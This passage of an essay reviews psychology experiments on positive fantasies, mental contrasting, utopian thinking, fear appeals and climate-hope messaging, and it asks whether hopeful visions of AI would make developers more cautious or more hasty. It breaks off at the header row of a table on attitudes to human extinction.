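Participants in the shoe experiment had nothing to act on, so in the second experiment fifty students were led to expect a task, writing an essay for a $200 prize. Half imagined that they had won and that everything about the prize went well, and half imagined that they might not win and that things went badly. They then rated how excited, enthusiastic and active they felt, from 1 to 5. The average was 2.2 after the positive fantasies and 2.8 after the negative ones. Kappes and Oettingen measured feelings, not essays, so the result doesn't show whether the positive fantasies would have made anyone write worse. It's also possible that the negative fantasies raised energy and the positive ones had no effect.

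The third experiment used a neutral comparison to separate those possibilities. Students wrote either about a coming week in which everything went really well or just about the coming week. Of the 49 who started, 40 returned a week later. On the same energy scale, the positive group had averaged 2.3 at the start and the neutral group 3.0. A week later, the positive group also reported having coped less well, averaging 5.7 against 6.6 on seven-point scales.

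This is the only one of the four experiments that followed people beyond the laboratory, but two problems weaken its second finding. One of the seven questions asked how the week compared with what the student had imagined, and another asked how disappointed she was. A student who had imagined a perfect week would probably answer both more negatively after an ordinary one, even if she had worked as hard as everyone else. Also, six of the 23 students in the positive group did not return, compared with three of the 26 in the neutral group.

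The fourth experiment is the most relevant to AI. Eighty students arrived after at least four hours without food or drink and ate six dry, salty crackers, supposedly to clean their palates during a taste test. Half could then drink as much water as they wanted, and half stayed thirsty. Each student then read and imagined a scene in which she either got an A in an exam or drank a big glass of ice water. Among students who had drunk, blood pressure fell by 7.1 points after the exam scene and by 1.6 after the water scene. Among thirsty students, it fell by 4.5 points after the water scene and did not change after the exam scene, although the difference between these two groups could be due to chance. Kappes and Oettingen conclude that a fantasy lowers energy when it satisfies a pressing need. On their account, imagining success relaxes people much as achieving it would.

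The samples were small and several of the results were close to the threshold for significance. Results like these often shrink when an experiment is repeated with more people. But they agree with earlier studies in which Oettingen followed people over time. In one, with Doris Mayer, students who had a crush on somebody completed short scenarios about how things might go. Those with rosier fantasies were less likely to have started a relationship with that person five months later. Kappes and Oettingen recount that positive fantasies also predicted worse results among people entering the job market, recovering from hip surgery or trying to lose weight. People with such fantasies put in less effort, for example by sending fewer job applications. By contrast, people who expected to succeed generally tried harder and did better.

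Both of these correlations could have other causes. Expectations come from past experience, so people with high expectations may already be more capable. A student whose exams are going badly may daydream to escape. The experiments addressed the second problem by randomly assigning who fantasised, but they did not try to change anyone's expectations. So the evidence that idealised fantasies reduce effort is somewhat stronger than the evidence that raising expectations would increase it.

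### Adding the obstacle

In one experiment that Kappes and Oettingen cite, people who imagined playing darts perfectly scored lower than people who imagined missing and correcting their aim. Mental contrasting, a technique Oettingen developed, also has people imagine what could go wrong. As *Effects of mental contrasting on sleep and associations with stress* describes it, a person does the following:

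1. She names a wish that is important to her and feasible.
2. She vividly imagines the best outcome.
3. She identifies the main obstacle within herself.
4. She vividly imagines that obstacle.

Suppose an engineer wants to finish testing an AI model for dangerous abilities before its release. She imagines handing over a complete report that she trusts. Then she recognises that she tends to give in when her manager is in a hurry, and she imagines a meeting where she does. Many versions of the technique add a plan in the form "if this happens, I will do that". Hers might be "if my manager asks me to skip a test, I will ask for the request in writing".

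According to *Mind wandering via mental contrasting as a tool for behavior change*, the exercise strengthens the mental link between the obstacle and the action that would overcome it. The plan is meant for moments when a person might slip back into an old habit. *The Self-Regulation of Conformity* states that such plans work only for people who are fully determined to reach the goal.

Wang, Wang and Gai (2021) explain in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* that the effect of mental contrasting depends on how likely people think success is. Setting a wish against the obstacle to it leads people to commit to the wish if they think success is likely, and to postpone it or give it up if they think success is unlikely. Postponing or giving up can be sensible, because it frees them for something they can achieve.

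Wang and colleagues pooled 24 trials in which people combined mental contrasting with if-then plans to reach goals such as exercising more or finishing a course. The average effect was g = 0.34, or 0.24 after a correction for unpublished failures. But two studies of online courses supplied 13,909 of the 15,907 participants, and their effects were only 0.09 and 0.06. The average is higher because the pooling gave small studies more weight than their share of participants. In the remaining trials, people who did the exercise with an experimenter benefited more (0.47) than those who followed written or online instructions (0.28). The smaller effects are more relevant to published visions, which technologists mostly read alone.

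The trials don't confirm that expectations matter. Only nine recorded how likely participants thought they were to succeed. In those nine, the effect was larger where expectations were lower (0.48 against 0.30), but the difference could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues point out that most trials asked people to choose feasible goals, so hardly anyone had low expectations. The claim that mental contrasting leads people who doubt they will succeed to let go of their goals therefore depends on other research, much of it by Oettingen and her colleagues.

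If the claim is right, it matters a good deal for fatalistic acceleration. Suppose an engineer would like a slower pace but believes that companies will build AI at full speed whatever she does. After picturing a careful path and then the rivals, investors and governments in its way, she should become more willing to give up her wish. A colleague who thinks the leading companies could reach an agreement should come out of the same exercise more determined to help bring it about. A vision that honestly describes the obstacles would then discourage fatalists unless it also gave good reason to think that people could overcome them. The trials concerned private goals, though researchers have also asked people to contrast an ideal society with the present one.

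### Waiting and working

The findings on patience and on energy can both be right, because the experiments measure different things. A participant who chooses €35 in 45 days only has to press a button and wait, but one who wants an A has to study. Imagining a pleasant summer could make it easier to turn down €20 and also make tonight's revision feel less urgent. Rösch and colleagues, citing Oettingen's work, similarly warn that lasting changes in behaviour may require people to identify obstacles, and that merely fantasising about a good event can make people less likely to work towards it. The trial in which people became more patient but lost no extra weight fits this explanation.

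The imagined events also differed in how realistic they were. Researchers who study patience usually ask participants to imagine a positive but realistic event, such as a family reunion in a park, and describe who is there and what they can see. Kappes and Oettingen asked participants to imagine a week in which everything went really well. This difference may explain some of the disagreement. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to imagine either a realistic or an idealised event, then measuring both their patience and their effort.

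A company that postpones an AI launch gives up an earlier reward, which is at least loosely like turning down the €20. But the delay reduces risk only if people use it for difficult safety research. A vision of a positive future could make the same person more willing to postpone the launch but less energetic about the research.

The experiment with thirsty students suggests that whether positive fantasies slow AI development by draining developers' energy depends on what the developer wants and what the vision shows her. A researcher who longs to cure Alzheimer's disease, and who reads about a world without it, might work less hard on the AI system she hopes will find the cure. But if she longs for AI to be safe, reading about a world in which it is might make her work less hard on safety. Stories of a good AI future often invite readers to enjoy that safety. Readers of the entries to the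 Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding contest, for example, could enjoy a world in which somebody had already solved the safety problem.

If researchers put less effort into safety, the case for waiting would also weaken. In the earlier worked example, a year's delay removed half a percentage point of risk and had drawbacks equivalent to adding about 0.3 points, so the developer waited. If complacent researchers achieved only half as much in that year, the delay would remove a quarter of a point, and she would do better to launch at once. Fantasies that reduced everyone's effort equally might delay the launch, but they would also delay the safety research that justified waiting.

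It is unclear whether these effects would change how fast a company works. One was a fall of a few points in blood pressure, measured minutes after a daydream about shoes or exams, whereas an engineer has deadlines, colleagues and company shares to think about. The participants were mostly students, patients, dieters, smokers and online volunteers, and the stakes were small sums of money, a grade or a snack. Their goals were also private, so a student's poor essay would harm nobody else, and no investor was pressing her to finish it.

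The experiments on patience also leave out rivals. The €35 arrives in 45 days regardless of what anyone else does. Rösch and colleagues note that a smaller, certain reward is sometimes a better choice than a larger one that may never come. A developer who expects a competitor to launch first could value the later, safer outcome highly and still refuse to wait for it.

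## Experiments on imagining a better society

Reading about a good AI future is closer to utopian thinking than to imagining a personal goal, such as getting an A, because that future involves a whole society and nobody can bring it about alone. In several experiments, people who spent a few minutes imagining a better society said they were more willing to help change their own. But an AI engineer who wants to change society might just as easily build faster as slow down.

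### What a utopia can do to the person imagining it

Kashima and Fernando's *Utopia and Ideology in Cultural Dynamics* describes three functions that the sociologist Ruth Levitas thought a utopia can serve. People can treat the ideal society as a goal and work towards it (change), use it as a standard to see where the present society falls short (criticism), or escape into it and leave the present as it is (compensation). A nurse on an understaffed ward who imagines a perfectly run hospital might join a campaign for more staff, grow angrier about her own ward, or just daydream through a bad shift.

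One way a positive future could backfire is compensation, where imagining it makes people complacent. An engineer who is uneasy about her work could read about a world in which AI has turned out well, feel better, and carry on as before.

### Describing one's own ideal society

In *Functions of Utopia*, Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2018) tested for all three functions, first by surveying 341 adults in three samples, two American and one British. Participants wrote about an ideal society for about five minutes and then answered questions. In all three samples, people who valued utopian thinking and often did it were more willing to act for change, for example by volunteering, donating or talking to their families. They were also more drawn to escapism. In two samples they were less satisfied with their society, but not among Americans surveyed a month after the 2016 presidential election.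 The link with escapism may mean little, since people who like to daydream will probably score high on both measures.

The second study was an experiment with 201 Americans. Some answered the questions straight away, while the others first described their own utopia. On seven-point scales, the utopia groups averaged 4.76 for willingness to act, against 4.34 for the comparison group, a difference of about a third of the usual spread between individuals. The utopia groups were less satisfied with society (2.61 against 3.18) and about as interested in escapism (4.34 against 4.24).

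Since the comparison group had written nothing, writing about any social topic might have had the same effect. The third study dealt with this by assigning 197 Americans to write about one of the following:

- an ordinary day in their life
- the society they live in
- a utopia
- a utopia, then the society they live in
- the society they live in, then a utopia

People who wrote only about a utopia, or about a utopia and then the present, were more willing to act and less satisfied with society than people who imagined no utopia. Those who wrote about the present first and then a utopia did not differ from people who imagined none. An essay that opens with today's troubles and closes with a bright future follows this ineffective order.

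Fernando and colleagues take the third study as evidence that utopian thinking works through mental contrasting, but it only partly supports this. The order in which participants described the utopia and the present mattered, as Oettingen's research on private goals would predict. But describing the present after the utopia had no more effect than imagining the utopia alone, and on her account imagining it alone should have been mere indulgence. Fernando and colleagues suggest that people who describe an ideal society compare it with their own without being asked. That is plausible, but they did not check whether participants made this comparison.

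Their results also seem to conflict with those of Kappes and Oettingen, whose students had less energy after imagining an ideal week. Both could be right, because a person can intend to volunteer and still lack the energy to do it. The groups in the third study had only about forty people each. Fernando and colleagues calculated that the two experiments had only a 56 percent chance of detecting an effect slightly smaller than the one on willingness to act, so the experiments may have missed a modest increase in escapism.

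The drop in satisfaction may matter more for AI than the rise in willingness to act. In the decision model, the developer who waited when the good outcome was worth 200 years of present life would build instead if she valued each year of the present about 40 percent less. A half-point drop on a satisfaction scale does not translate into such a loss, since people can think their society unjust and still enjoy their lives. But a vision that makes the present look worse pushes readers towards haste, even if it also makes them want to do something useful.

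### Hope, fear and the climate

People building AI who think it may kill everyone are already afraid, so it matters how imagining a hopeful future affects fear. Daysh, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *The Future Will Be Green, or Not at All*, studied this with Americans who accepted that people are at least partly responsible for climate change. Some imagined a future in which people had largely dealt with the problem, and others imagined one in which they had not. Each participant chose three pictures to match that future and wrote about it for at least three minutes. Everyone then rated their hope, their fear and their willingness to act, for example by protesting, voting, donating or using less energy.

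The first experiment, with 413 people, was exploratory. Daysh and colleagues registered their predictions in advance for the second, with 440 people, and added a group who wrote about the state of the climate today. These were the averages on seven-point scales:

| Experiment | What people imagined | Hope | Fear | Willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Utopia | 3.62 | 3.80 | 4.01 |
| First | Dystopia | 3.06 | 4.15 | 3.80 |
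| First | No task | 3.40 | 3.81 | 3.63 |
| Second | Utopia | 3.74 | 3.39 | 3.62 |
| Second | Dystopia | 2.79 | 4.40 | 3.96 |
| Second | The climate today | 2.85 | 4.22 | 3.93 |
| Second | No task | 3.18 | 3.43 | 3.35 |

Imagining the utopia made people more willing to act in the first experiment but had no reliable overall effect in the second. Daysh and colleagues' explanation is that the utopia raised hope but lowered fear, and that both feelings go with willingness to act. They estimate that the change in hope contributed +0.11 and the change in fear −0.12, so the two cancelled out. In the second experiment, willingness also correlated more strongly with fear (0.48) than with hope (0.18). But participants were not assigned to feel hopeful or afraid, and people who care more about the climate may simply be both more frightened and more willing to act.

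People who imagined the dystopia were more willing to act than people given no task, but no more willing than those who wrote about the climate today. So thinking about the actual problem may be about as motivating as imagining a catastrophe.

If the same holds for AI, a picture of AI going well could weaken a motive that now makes some builders careful. *Expanding the Horizon of Possibility* proposes that imagining a bad future and a good one together may work best. The bad future would loosen people's attachment to the way things are, and the good one would give them something to build instead. Daysh and colleagues did not test this, since no participant imagined both futures.

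*Imagining a Positive Future* reports two further experiments, one on climate change with 301 participants and one on economic equality with 489. In both, imagining that society had solved the problem increased support for collective action through hope. An effect through hope can occur without an overall effect, though, as Daysh and colleagues' second experiment shows. In the climate experiment, imagining success also made it seem more achievable, as Rösch and colleagues suggested vivid images can do.

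### Green and high-tech utopias

Most participants in these experiments made up their own ideal society, but people who read a published vision get somebody else's. Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues (2020), in *Greens or space invaders*, gave participants one of two ready-made utopias. The green utopia had clean energy, protected habitats and "just enough to share". The Sci-Fi utopia had wealth for everyone and "advanced computers, robots and appliances" that met almost every need. The Sci-Fi utopia is much closer to a future transformed by AI.

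In the first experiment, with 124 Americans, neither utopia increased people's motivation to change society on average. But people who liked the green utopia more were more motivated and more likely to give part of a $1 bonus to an environmental charity. Liking the Sci-Fi utopia was related to neither motivation nor donations. People who liked either utopia more also scored higher on compensation, so those who liked the Sci-Fi utopia seem to have found it consoling without becoming more motivated to change society. These findings are only suggestive, because each utopia group had only about forty people and liking was not randomly assigned.

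The second experiment, with 288 people, found that the green utopia made people more willing to act for the environment than the Sci-Fi utopia or a description of an ordinary day did. The comparison favoured the green utopia, since many of the questions were about the environment. But some were about how hard people strive to sustain or improve the economy, and the Sci-Fi utopia did not raise those scores either. So, at least among the general public, a vision of technological abundance did not seem to create much urgency about growth.

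*Greens or space invaders* attributes part of the difference to participative efficacy, the belief that ordinary people can help create a society. People held this belief more strongly about the green utopia. Anyone can recycle or join a campaign, but few people can design a robot. Many people also expect technology to advance whatever they do, so they may see no need to push for it.

An AI engineer differs from the public because she is one of the few people who can design the robot. The utopia that left the public unmoved could strongly motivate her, and the most obvious way for her to bring it closer is to build faster. She may share the public's belief that the technology is coming anyway, but builders can treat that belief as a reason to speed up.

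### Kindness, politics and possibility

Paul Bain and colleagues (2013) examined what makes people support different changes to society. *More Than Idyll Speculation*, a review by Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), reports that the only consistent motivator was the expectation that a change would make people more caring and moral. The review's explanation is that many people believe societies naturally become more competent and technologically advanced but less warm, so they think warmth needs their help.

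People may also want less abundance than writers of utopias assume. Kashima and Fernando describe a survey in which people in dozens of countries rated their ideal society from 0 to 100 on qualities such as freedom, equality of opportunity and technological progress. National averages ranged from about 61 in South Korea to 84 in Mexico. A vision of a future with AI in which people have ever more of everything may therefore be less attractive than one in which they have enough and treat each other well. A pause for safety would also fit more easily into the second vision.

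The effect of a utopia also depends on who imagines it. In experiments for *(Im)possible Worlds*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Kent, Panayiotou (2020) found that imagining an ideal world rather than a realistic one made liberals reject the existing political system and conservatives support it. But in studies just before the 2016 American and 2017 British elections, people who imagined an ideal world were more critical of the system, whatever their politics. By analogy, employees who are content with how AI companies operate might become more content after reading a hopeful essay, unless a change of course already seemed possible.

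Panayiotou also found that utopias seem further away than dystopias, which suggests that a good AI future will be harder to believe in than a bad one. Two other studies linked idealistic beliefs about social change to support for violence against other groups, while realistic beliefs tended to reduce that support. Follow-up experiments only partly confirmed this. If something similar happens between AI companies or countries, a vision in which one of them saves the world could increase hostility to its rivals. Armstrong and colleagues' race model predicts that greater hostility makes teams less careful.

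More recent experiments tested whether it helps to argue that a utopia is possible. *The vision approach to social change*, by Bleh, Masson and colleagues, reports three studies with 3,264 people in Germany and Austria, run between January 2024 and January 2025. Two groups imagined a society based on justice, sustainability, participation and solidarity. One then gave reasons why such a society could exist, and the other gave reasons why it could not. Two comparison groups described present society or a typical day.

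Arguing that the society was possible made it seem more possible to participants, but had relatively small effects on the other outcomes. This did not surprise Bleh and colleagues, because participants had already imagined the society, which may be motivating in itself, and the task drew attention to reasons without trying to change beliefs. Writing a few sentences of argument would probably do little to change the mind of an engineer who has believed for years that rivals will build AI anyway.

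Participants in the two later studies also said whether they would pay higher taxes or accept a lower standard of living for the sake of change. Willingness to do either is closer to restraint than willingness to sign a petition, because it involves giving something up.

### When engagement would mean restraint

Apart from the $1 bonus, these experiments measured what people said they would do. Fernando and colleagues acknowledge that real action often takes time, money or effort, while saying one wants change takes none. An AI developer who holds back a product may lose customers to a rival, and an employee who objects may lose her job. The participants, by contrast, were members of the public, mostly paid volunteers on survey websites.

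For AI, the larger problem is that Fernando and colleagues asked how much people wanted to act to change the direction in which their society is heading, but not which direction they wanted. A campaigner for a pause in AI development could give the highest answer, and so could the founders of Mechanize, who want to go faster. If a vision raised AI engineers' scores, it would still be unclear whether they had become more careful or more impatient. The climate experiments avoided this problem by asking about specific actions, such as using less energy. A test on AI engineers would have to do the same, for example by asking whether they would support delaying their own company's next model by six months.

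The content of a vision could also influence what kind of action people take. For example, two stories might both be set in 2045, in a world without Alzheimer's disease. In one, a brilliant laboratory reaches superintelligence before its rivals, and the cure follows within months. A reader who wants that world learns that she should help the right laboratory win. In the other, an engineer reports that a model has failed a safety test, and her company holds it back. Its main rival also holds back its model, under an agreement that inspectors can check. During the wait, doctors use existing AI systems to slow the disease, so the years before the cure are worth living through too. Patients and the wider public have a say in when the company launches the model.

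The second story gives the reader a role other than building faster, so participative efficacy could favour caution. It keeps the danger in view, so it is less likely to reduce the fear that makes some builders careful. It makes the present and the near future look worth having, and it shows people treating one another well, the quality that mattered most consistently in Bain and colleagues' research. But it would be harder to write convincingly, because a reader who doubts that rivals would ever accept inspectors will stop believing the story when the inspectors appear. To believe the first story, she only has to accept that somebody wins.

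## Experiments with hopeful and threatening messages about health and climate

Experiments with messages about smoking, vaccines, climate change and other dangers largely contradict the claim that fear paralyses people, and give only weak support to the claim that hope gets them to act. Advocates of positive visions often make both claims.

### Frightening messages

A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger to get people to protect themselves. Most theories of fear appeals hold that readers judge how bad the threat is and whether they can do anything about it. The first judgement depends on how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. The second, which psychologists call efficacy, depends on whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out.

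Suppose a dentist shows a patient photographs of diseased gums. If the patient thinks that flossing prevents gum disease and that he can keep it up, he will probably start to floss. If he thinks his gums are past saving, he may try to get rid of the fear instead of the danger, for example by avoiding the dentist. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* calls the first response danger control and the second fear control.

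A fatalistic AI developer resembles a dental patient who believes he can't save his gums. If frightening people backfires when they don't believe they can reduce the danger, further warnings about AI will only make the developer stop listening.

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, tested this prediction by pooling 248 samples with 27,372 participants. In each experiment, some people saw a more frightening message than others did. On average, the more frightening message moved people towards what it recommended, with an effect of d = 0.29 (d can be read in the same way as g). At that size, the average person who saw the more frightening message was more persuaded than about 61 percent of the comparison group. Some kinds of message worked better than others:

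| Kind of message | Effect (d) |
|---|---|
| Assured people that they could act or that acting would work | 0.43 |
| Gave no such assurance | 0.21 |
| Recommended doing something once, such as getting vaccinated | 0.43 |
| Recommended doing something repeatedly, such as exercising | 0.21 |
| Stressed both how severe the harm was and the reader's own risk | 0.39 |
| Stressed only how severe the harm was | 0.23 |

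Assurance seems to help, but messages without it still worked. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no condition in which fear appeals reliably backfired. Very frightening messages did no worse than moderately frightening ones, although only 21 samples allowed that comparison.

The benefit of assurance is less certain than it appears in the table, because most experiments used only one kind of message, and those that offered assurance may have differed from the rest in other ways. A few experiments tested both kinds. In one experiment on antismoking messages, the threat had no effect without strong assurance (−0.01) and a large effect with it (0.81). In another, the threat worked about equally well with assurance (0.52) and without it (0.59).

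*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute over whether fear appeals work, in which critics argue that they make people defensive and succeed only in rare cases. Even if fear appeals work on average, individual messages can backfire. *Misinformation lingers in memory* recounts a study by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, meant to promote vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. Researchers also have less evidence about what people do than about what they think. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one study that measured behaviour. In that study, the frightening message made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

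In Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis, some messages mentioned death and discouraged something that boosted people's self-esteem, such as tanning or daring driving. Their average effect was −0.11, the only negative average for any kind of message. It came from just 18 samples and could easily be due to chance. But in two of three small samples of people strongly committed to drink-driving, such a message had a large effect opposite to the one intended. These results are especially relevant to AI developers because many are proud of the systems they build, and a warning that AI may kill everyone implies that they should stop or slow that work.

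Warnings about AI also differ from most fear appeals because they often don't include a recommended action. Researchers judge a fear appeal by whether people move towards its recommendation. A warning about smoking is unlikely to make smokers smoke more, but a frightened AI developer may well conclude, as Coxon said his colleagues had, that she should build the technology before somebody less careful does. So if fear does get developers to act, it could make them hurry.

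### Reminders of death

According to terror management theory, people hold on to beliefs and values that make life seem meaningful because this helps them cope with knowing that they will die. A reminder of death should therefore make them defend those beliefs and values more strongly. If so, telling a developer that AI could kill her might strengthen her faith in technological progress, and a hopeful vision would avoid that problem.

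In the standard experiment, participants write about their own death or about something neutral, such as watching television. After a short distraction, they rate two essays, one that praises their country and one that criticises it. The theory predicts that people who wrote about death will prefer the patriotic essay more strongly. Jeff Greenberg and colleagues reported this result in 1994, and researchers have published hundreds of related studies.

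In *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019), 21 American laboratories tried to repeat the 1994 experiment with more than 2,200 participants. Klein and colleagues chose it because they expected it to work, and they wanted to know whether advice from the original researchers made a replication more successful. About half of the laboratories, chosen at random, received that advice, and the others worked from the published article. Neither group found the effect. Klein and colleagues say this does not prove that the effect is unreal. The experiments ran from September 2016 to May 2017, around Donald Trump's first election, and at least one of the original researchers said they would not have run the study then.

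Later evidence makes bad timing a less likely explanation. *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* (Bayesian Spectacles) analysed the data in many ways, most of which gave evidence against the effect. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) also failed to find the effect in further experiments. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* did not find it either, with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans. Another version of the theory says reminders of death make people follow whatever social norm is on their minds. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hildard and colleagues) pooled studies of that idea and found that correcting for unpublished failures often made the effect statistically indistinguishable from zero.

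A more basic part of the theory has been replicated. *Registered Replication Report* (Rife, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 22 laboratories in 11 countries, where 3,447 people wrote about either their own death or dental pain. Some of them then filled in the missing letters in words. For example, they could turn COFF and two blanks into "coffee" or "coffin". People who had written about death produced more death-related words, especially if they did the task straight away.

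A warning about extinction probably brings death to mind, but there is no good evidence that this makes people cling to their beliefs. Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested several of the theory's predictions about messages that mention death, and the data supported none of them. A developer may still dismiss a warning because it threatens her job or because she finds the argument weak, but a hopeful vision would remove neither reason.

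### What people are hopeful about

In an experiment Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding reported in 2016, Americans who read an optimistic message about progress in cutting carbon emissions were less motivated to help cut them than those who read a pessimistic one. The optimistic message made climate change seem less risky and less distressing. Imagining a green utopia likewise lowered people's fear in Daysh and colleagues' second experiment.

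Hope can also rest on different beliefs. One person may be hopeful about the climate because she just helped win a town vote for a wind farm, and another because she thinks scientists exaggerate. The psychologist Maria Ojala distinguished these kinds of hope in surveys of Swedish teenagers. Teenagers who were hopeful because people were taking action did more for the environment, while those whose hope rested on denying the problem did less.

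Jennifer Marlon and colleagues found a similar pattern among American adults in 2019, and they also asked about doubt. People who hoped that God or nature would take care of the problem were less supportive of climate policy, as were people who thought that humans could not affect the climate at all. But people who worried that humanity would not do what was needed were more supportive. If AI developers are similar, their restraint may depend less on whether they are optimists or pessimists than on whether they think people can still influence the outcome.

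*Hopium or empowering hope?* (Geiger, Dwyer and Swim, 2023) pooled 46 studies of hope and climate engagement. Engagement included supporting a carbon tax, eating less meat and looking up information. In the surveys, people who felt hopeful about actions they could take themselves were considerably more engaged (a correlation of 0.40, on a scale from −1 to 1). People whose hope rested on denial were considerably less engaged (−0.40). Hope about climate change in general was only weakly linked to engagement (0.13).

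These correlations may exaggerate what hope does, because people who are already active have more reason to feel hopeful about acting. The experiments are a better test, and their average effect was only 0.08. At that size, the average person in the hopeful group was more engaged than about 53 percent of the comparison group. The results varied with what people heard or did:

| What the message or exercise conveyed | Number tested | Effect on engagement (d) |
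|---|---|---|
| Conditions can stay as they are if people act | 3 | −0.19 (may be chance) |
| Society can deal with the problem | 12 | 0.05 (may be chance) |
| The problem is important | 6 | 0.12 (may be chance) |
| People like the reader can make a difference | 2 | 0.18 (may be chance) |
| Several of these at once | 8 | 0.04 (may be chance) |
| A training programme or simulation | 2 | 0.49 |

Most positive visions of AI are most like the messages in the second row. They show that society could reach a good outcome but give the reader no particular role in reaching it. In the climate experiments, such messages did not reduce engagement, and they increased it little or not at all.

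Messages about keeping things as they are did worst (first row), which fits poorly with the decision model, where a more valuable present favoured waiting. This may be chance, since there were only three tests. Or people may value what they have but not find preserving it an exciting cause.

The results in the last row look the most promising, but they come from the weakest design. Both studies compared the same people before and after an exercise, with no comparison group, so participants may have given the answers they thought the organisers wanted. One of the exercises, the World Climate Simulation, is still worth testing properly with AI developers. Players act as national delegates, negotiate emissions cuts and use a computer model to see how their deal would affect temperatures. A version in which engineers from rival laboratories negotiated a slower pace of development could change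 how likely they think rivals are to hold back.

It is also unclear whether hope made the successful messages work. Geiger and colleagues checked whether the messages that raised hope most also raised engagement most, and found no relationship once they left out one unusual study. A message might therefore help by showing people what to do, with hope as a by-product.

Nearly all the experiments measured engagement immediately after the message, and most participants were students or members of the public. A few studies looked at farmers, environmental educators or climate activists. None focused on people who work for oil companies, who would be the closest equivalent to AI developers because their jobs depend on the activity that others want to slow down.

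### Doom and the future in 63 countries

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 ways of promoting climate action in an experiment with 59,440 people in 63 countries. A comparison group read a passage from *Great Expectations*. Everyone then answered questions about their belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share a climate message on social media. Finally, they could help to plant real trees by doing the tedious task of searching pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Each completed page paid for one tree, up to eight.

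The doom message told people that climate change was happening faster than scientists had expected, and that if they worried only about polar bears and rising seas, they were "barely scratching the surface" of the possible terrors. In another exercise, participants wrote a letter to a young child who would read it in about 2055, describing what they had done and wanted to do to leave a healthy planet. In a separate exercise, they read about the dangers of warming and then wrote to themselves as if from 2030.

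The most effective exercise depended on the outcome. The doom message increased sharing the most, by 12.1 percent. The letter to a child increased policy support the most, by 2.6 points on a 100-point scale. The letter from 2030 also increased policy support, mainly among people who already believed at least moderately in climate change. None of the 11 exercises increased tree planting, and several reduced it, including the doom message and the letter to a child.

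The experiment can't settle whether tree planting fell because doom discouraged people or because the exercises took too long. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that some participants may have felt that planting a few trees was futile. But the letter to a child reduced planting too, and the exercises that reduced it were the ones that took longest, so participants may just have had less time or patience left for the number task. When the researchers adjusted for the time each exercise took, some of the negative effects remained and five other exercises seemed to increase planting.

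The doom message did reduce support for climate policy among people with low to moderate belief in climate change. Warnings about AI might likewise backfire with developers who doubt the danger. But fatalistic acceleration mainly concerns developers who already think AI may be catastrophic.

Neither letter was a typical positive vision. The letter from 2030 came with warnings of huge storms and food shortages. The letter to a child mentioned a flourishing world, but people mainly had to account for their own efforts and say how they wanted to be remembered. An AI developer could write a similar letter about what she did in 2026. She would have to include herself in the story, which she can avoid when she reads someone else's essay about 2045. But she might write either that she had slowed down or that she had hurried to cure diseases.

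Of the 11 exercises, the closest to a hopeful story about restraint was a text on successful collective action. It described the effort to restore the ozone layer and protests that led to new policies, and told readers there was still time to make a difference. The text increased policy support among people with moderate to high belief in climate change. This is modest evidence that examples of problems that others have solved can build support among people who are already worried.

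### News of a technical fix

The closest test of complacency comes from research on solar geoengineering, cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Critics fear that people who hear about it will see less need to cut emissions.

In 2016, Christine Merk and colleagues tested whether learning about spraying particles into the atmosphere changed how much people in Germany spent on offsetting carbon emissions. Among more than 650 participants, those who had learned about the technology bought more offsets than those who had not. They seem to have seen it as a threat in itself and as a sign of how serious climate change had become. This result is stronger evidence than most in this field because participants spent real money.

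American studies found more complacency. Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues reported in 2017 that learning about some ways of removing carbon dioxide from the air made climate change seem less threatening, which reduced support for cutting emissions. Two years later, Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues found that people worried less and gave less support to emission cuts when they read that geoengineering was a major solution. Describing it as disastrous also reduced support for the cuts. The effect was weaker when people read that geoengineering could solve only a small part of the problem.

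The nearest equivalent in AI to a major climate solution is the hope that AI systems will work out how to make their successors safe. A vision in which they do so could reassure developers, as a major climate solution reassured Raimi and colleagues' participants. It should be less likely to reassure them if AI systems only help with some of the work, and people still have to check it and sometimes halt a launch.

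Feeling reassured is sometimes reasonable. If AI systems could solve the safety problem soon, developers would have less reason to wait, and the right response in the decision model might be to launch earlier. Readers risk complacency when they treat a vivid fix in a story as evidence that a real one is near.

In the climate studies, good news was most likely to reduce effort when it made the danger seem smaller. Telling people only that society could succeed usually made little difference. The best evidence of benefit, though still weak, came when people had something to do themselves. These findings favour the 2045 story in which rival companies hold back their models over the one in which a laboratory wins the race. But, as in the utopia experiments, becoming more engaged may not make a developer want to slow down.

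## Experiments on human extinction and on AI

A few experiments are about human extinction or AI itself, so they come closer to an AI developer's choice than the experiments on health and climate. Only one of them had AI researchers as participants, and those researchers did not see a vision of the future.

### Losing a good future

The hope that positive visions will make builders careful starts from the idea that people mind losing a future more when they think it would be good. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested that idea with a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants considered these outcomes:

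- There is no catastrophe.
- A catastrophe kills 80 percent of the world's population.
- A catastrophe kills everyone.

Most people ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst. Schubert and colleagues asked those people which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 percent dead or the one between 80 percent dead and extinction. People who mainly count deaths will choose the first, since it involves four times as many deaths, while those who think mainly about the long run will choose the second. The second group finds extinction uniquely bad because the survivors of a lesser catastrophe could rebuild.

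Different groups read different versions. In one, humanity would go on to live for a very long time in a future "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or sadness, unless everyone died. These are the shares who found extinction uniquely bad:

| What participants read | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
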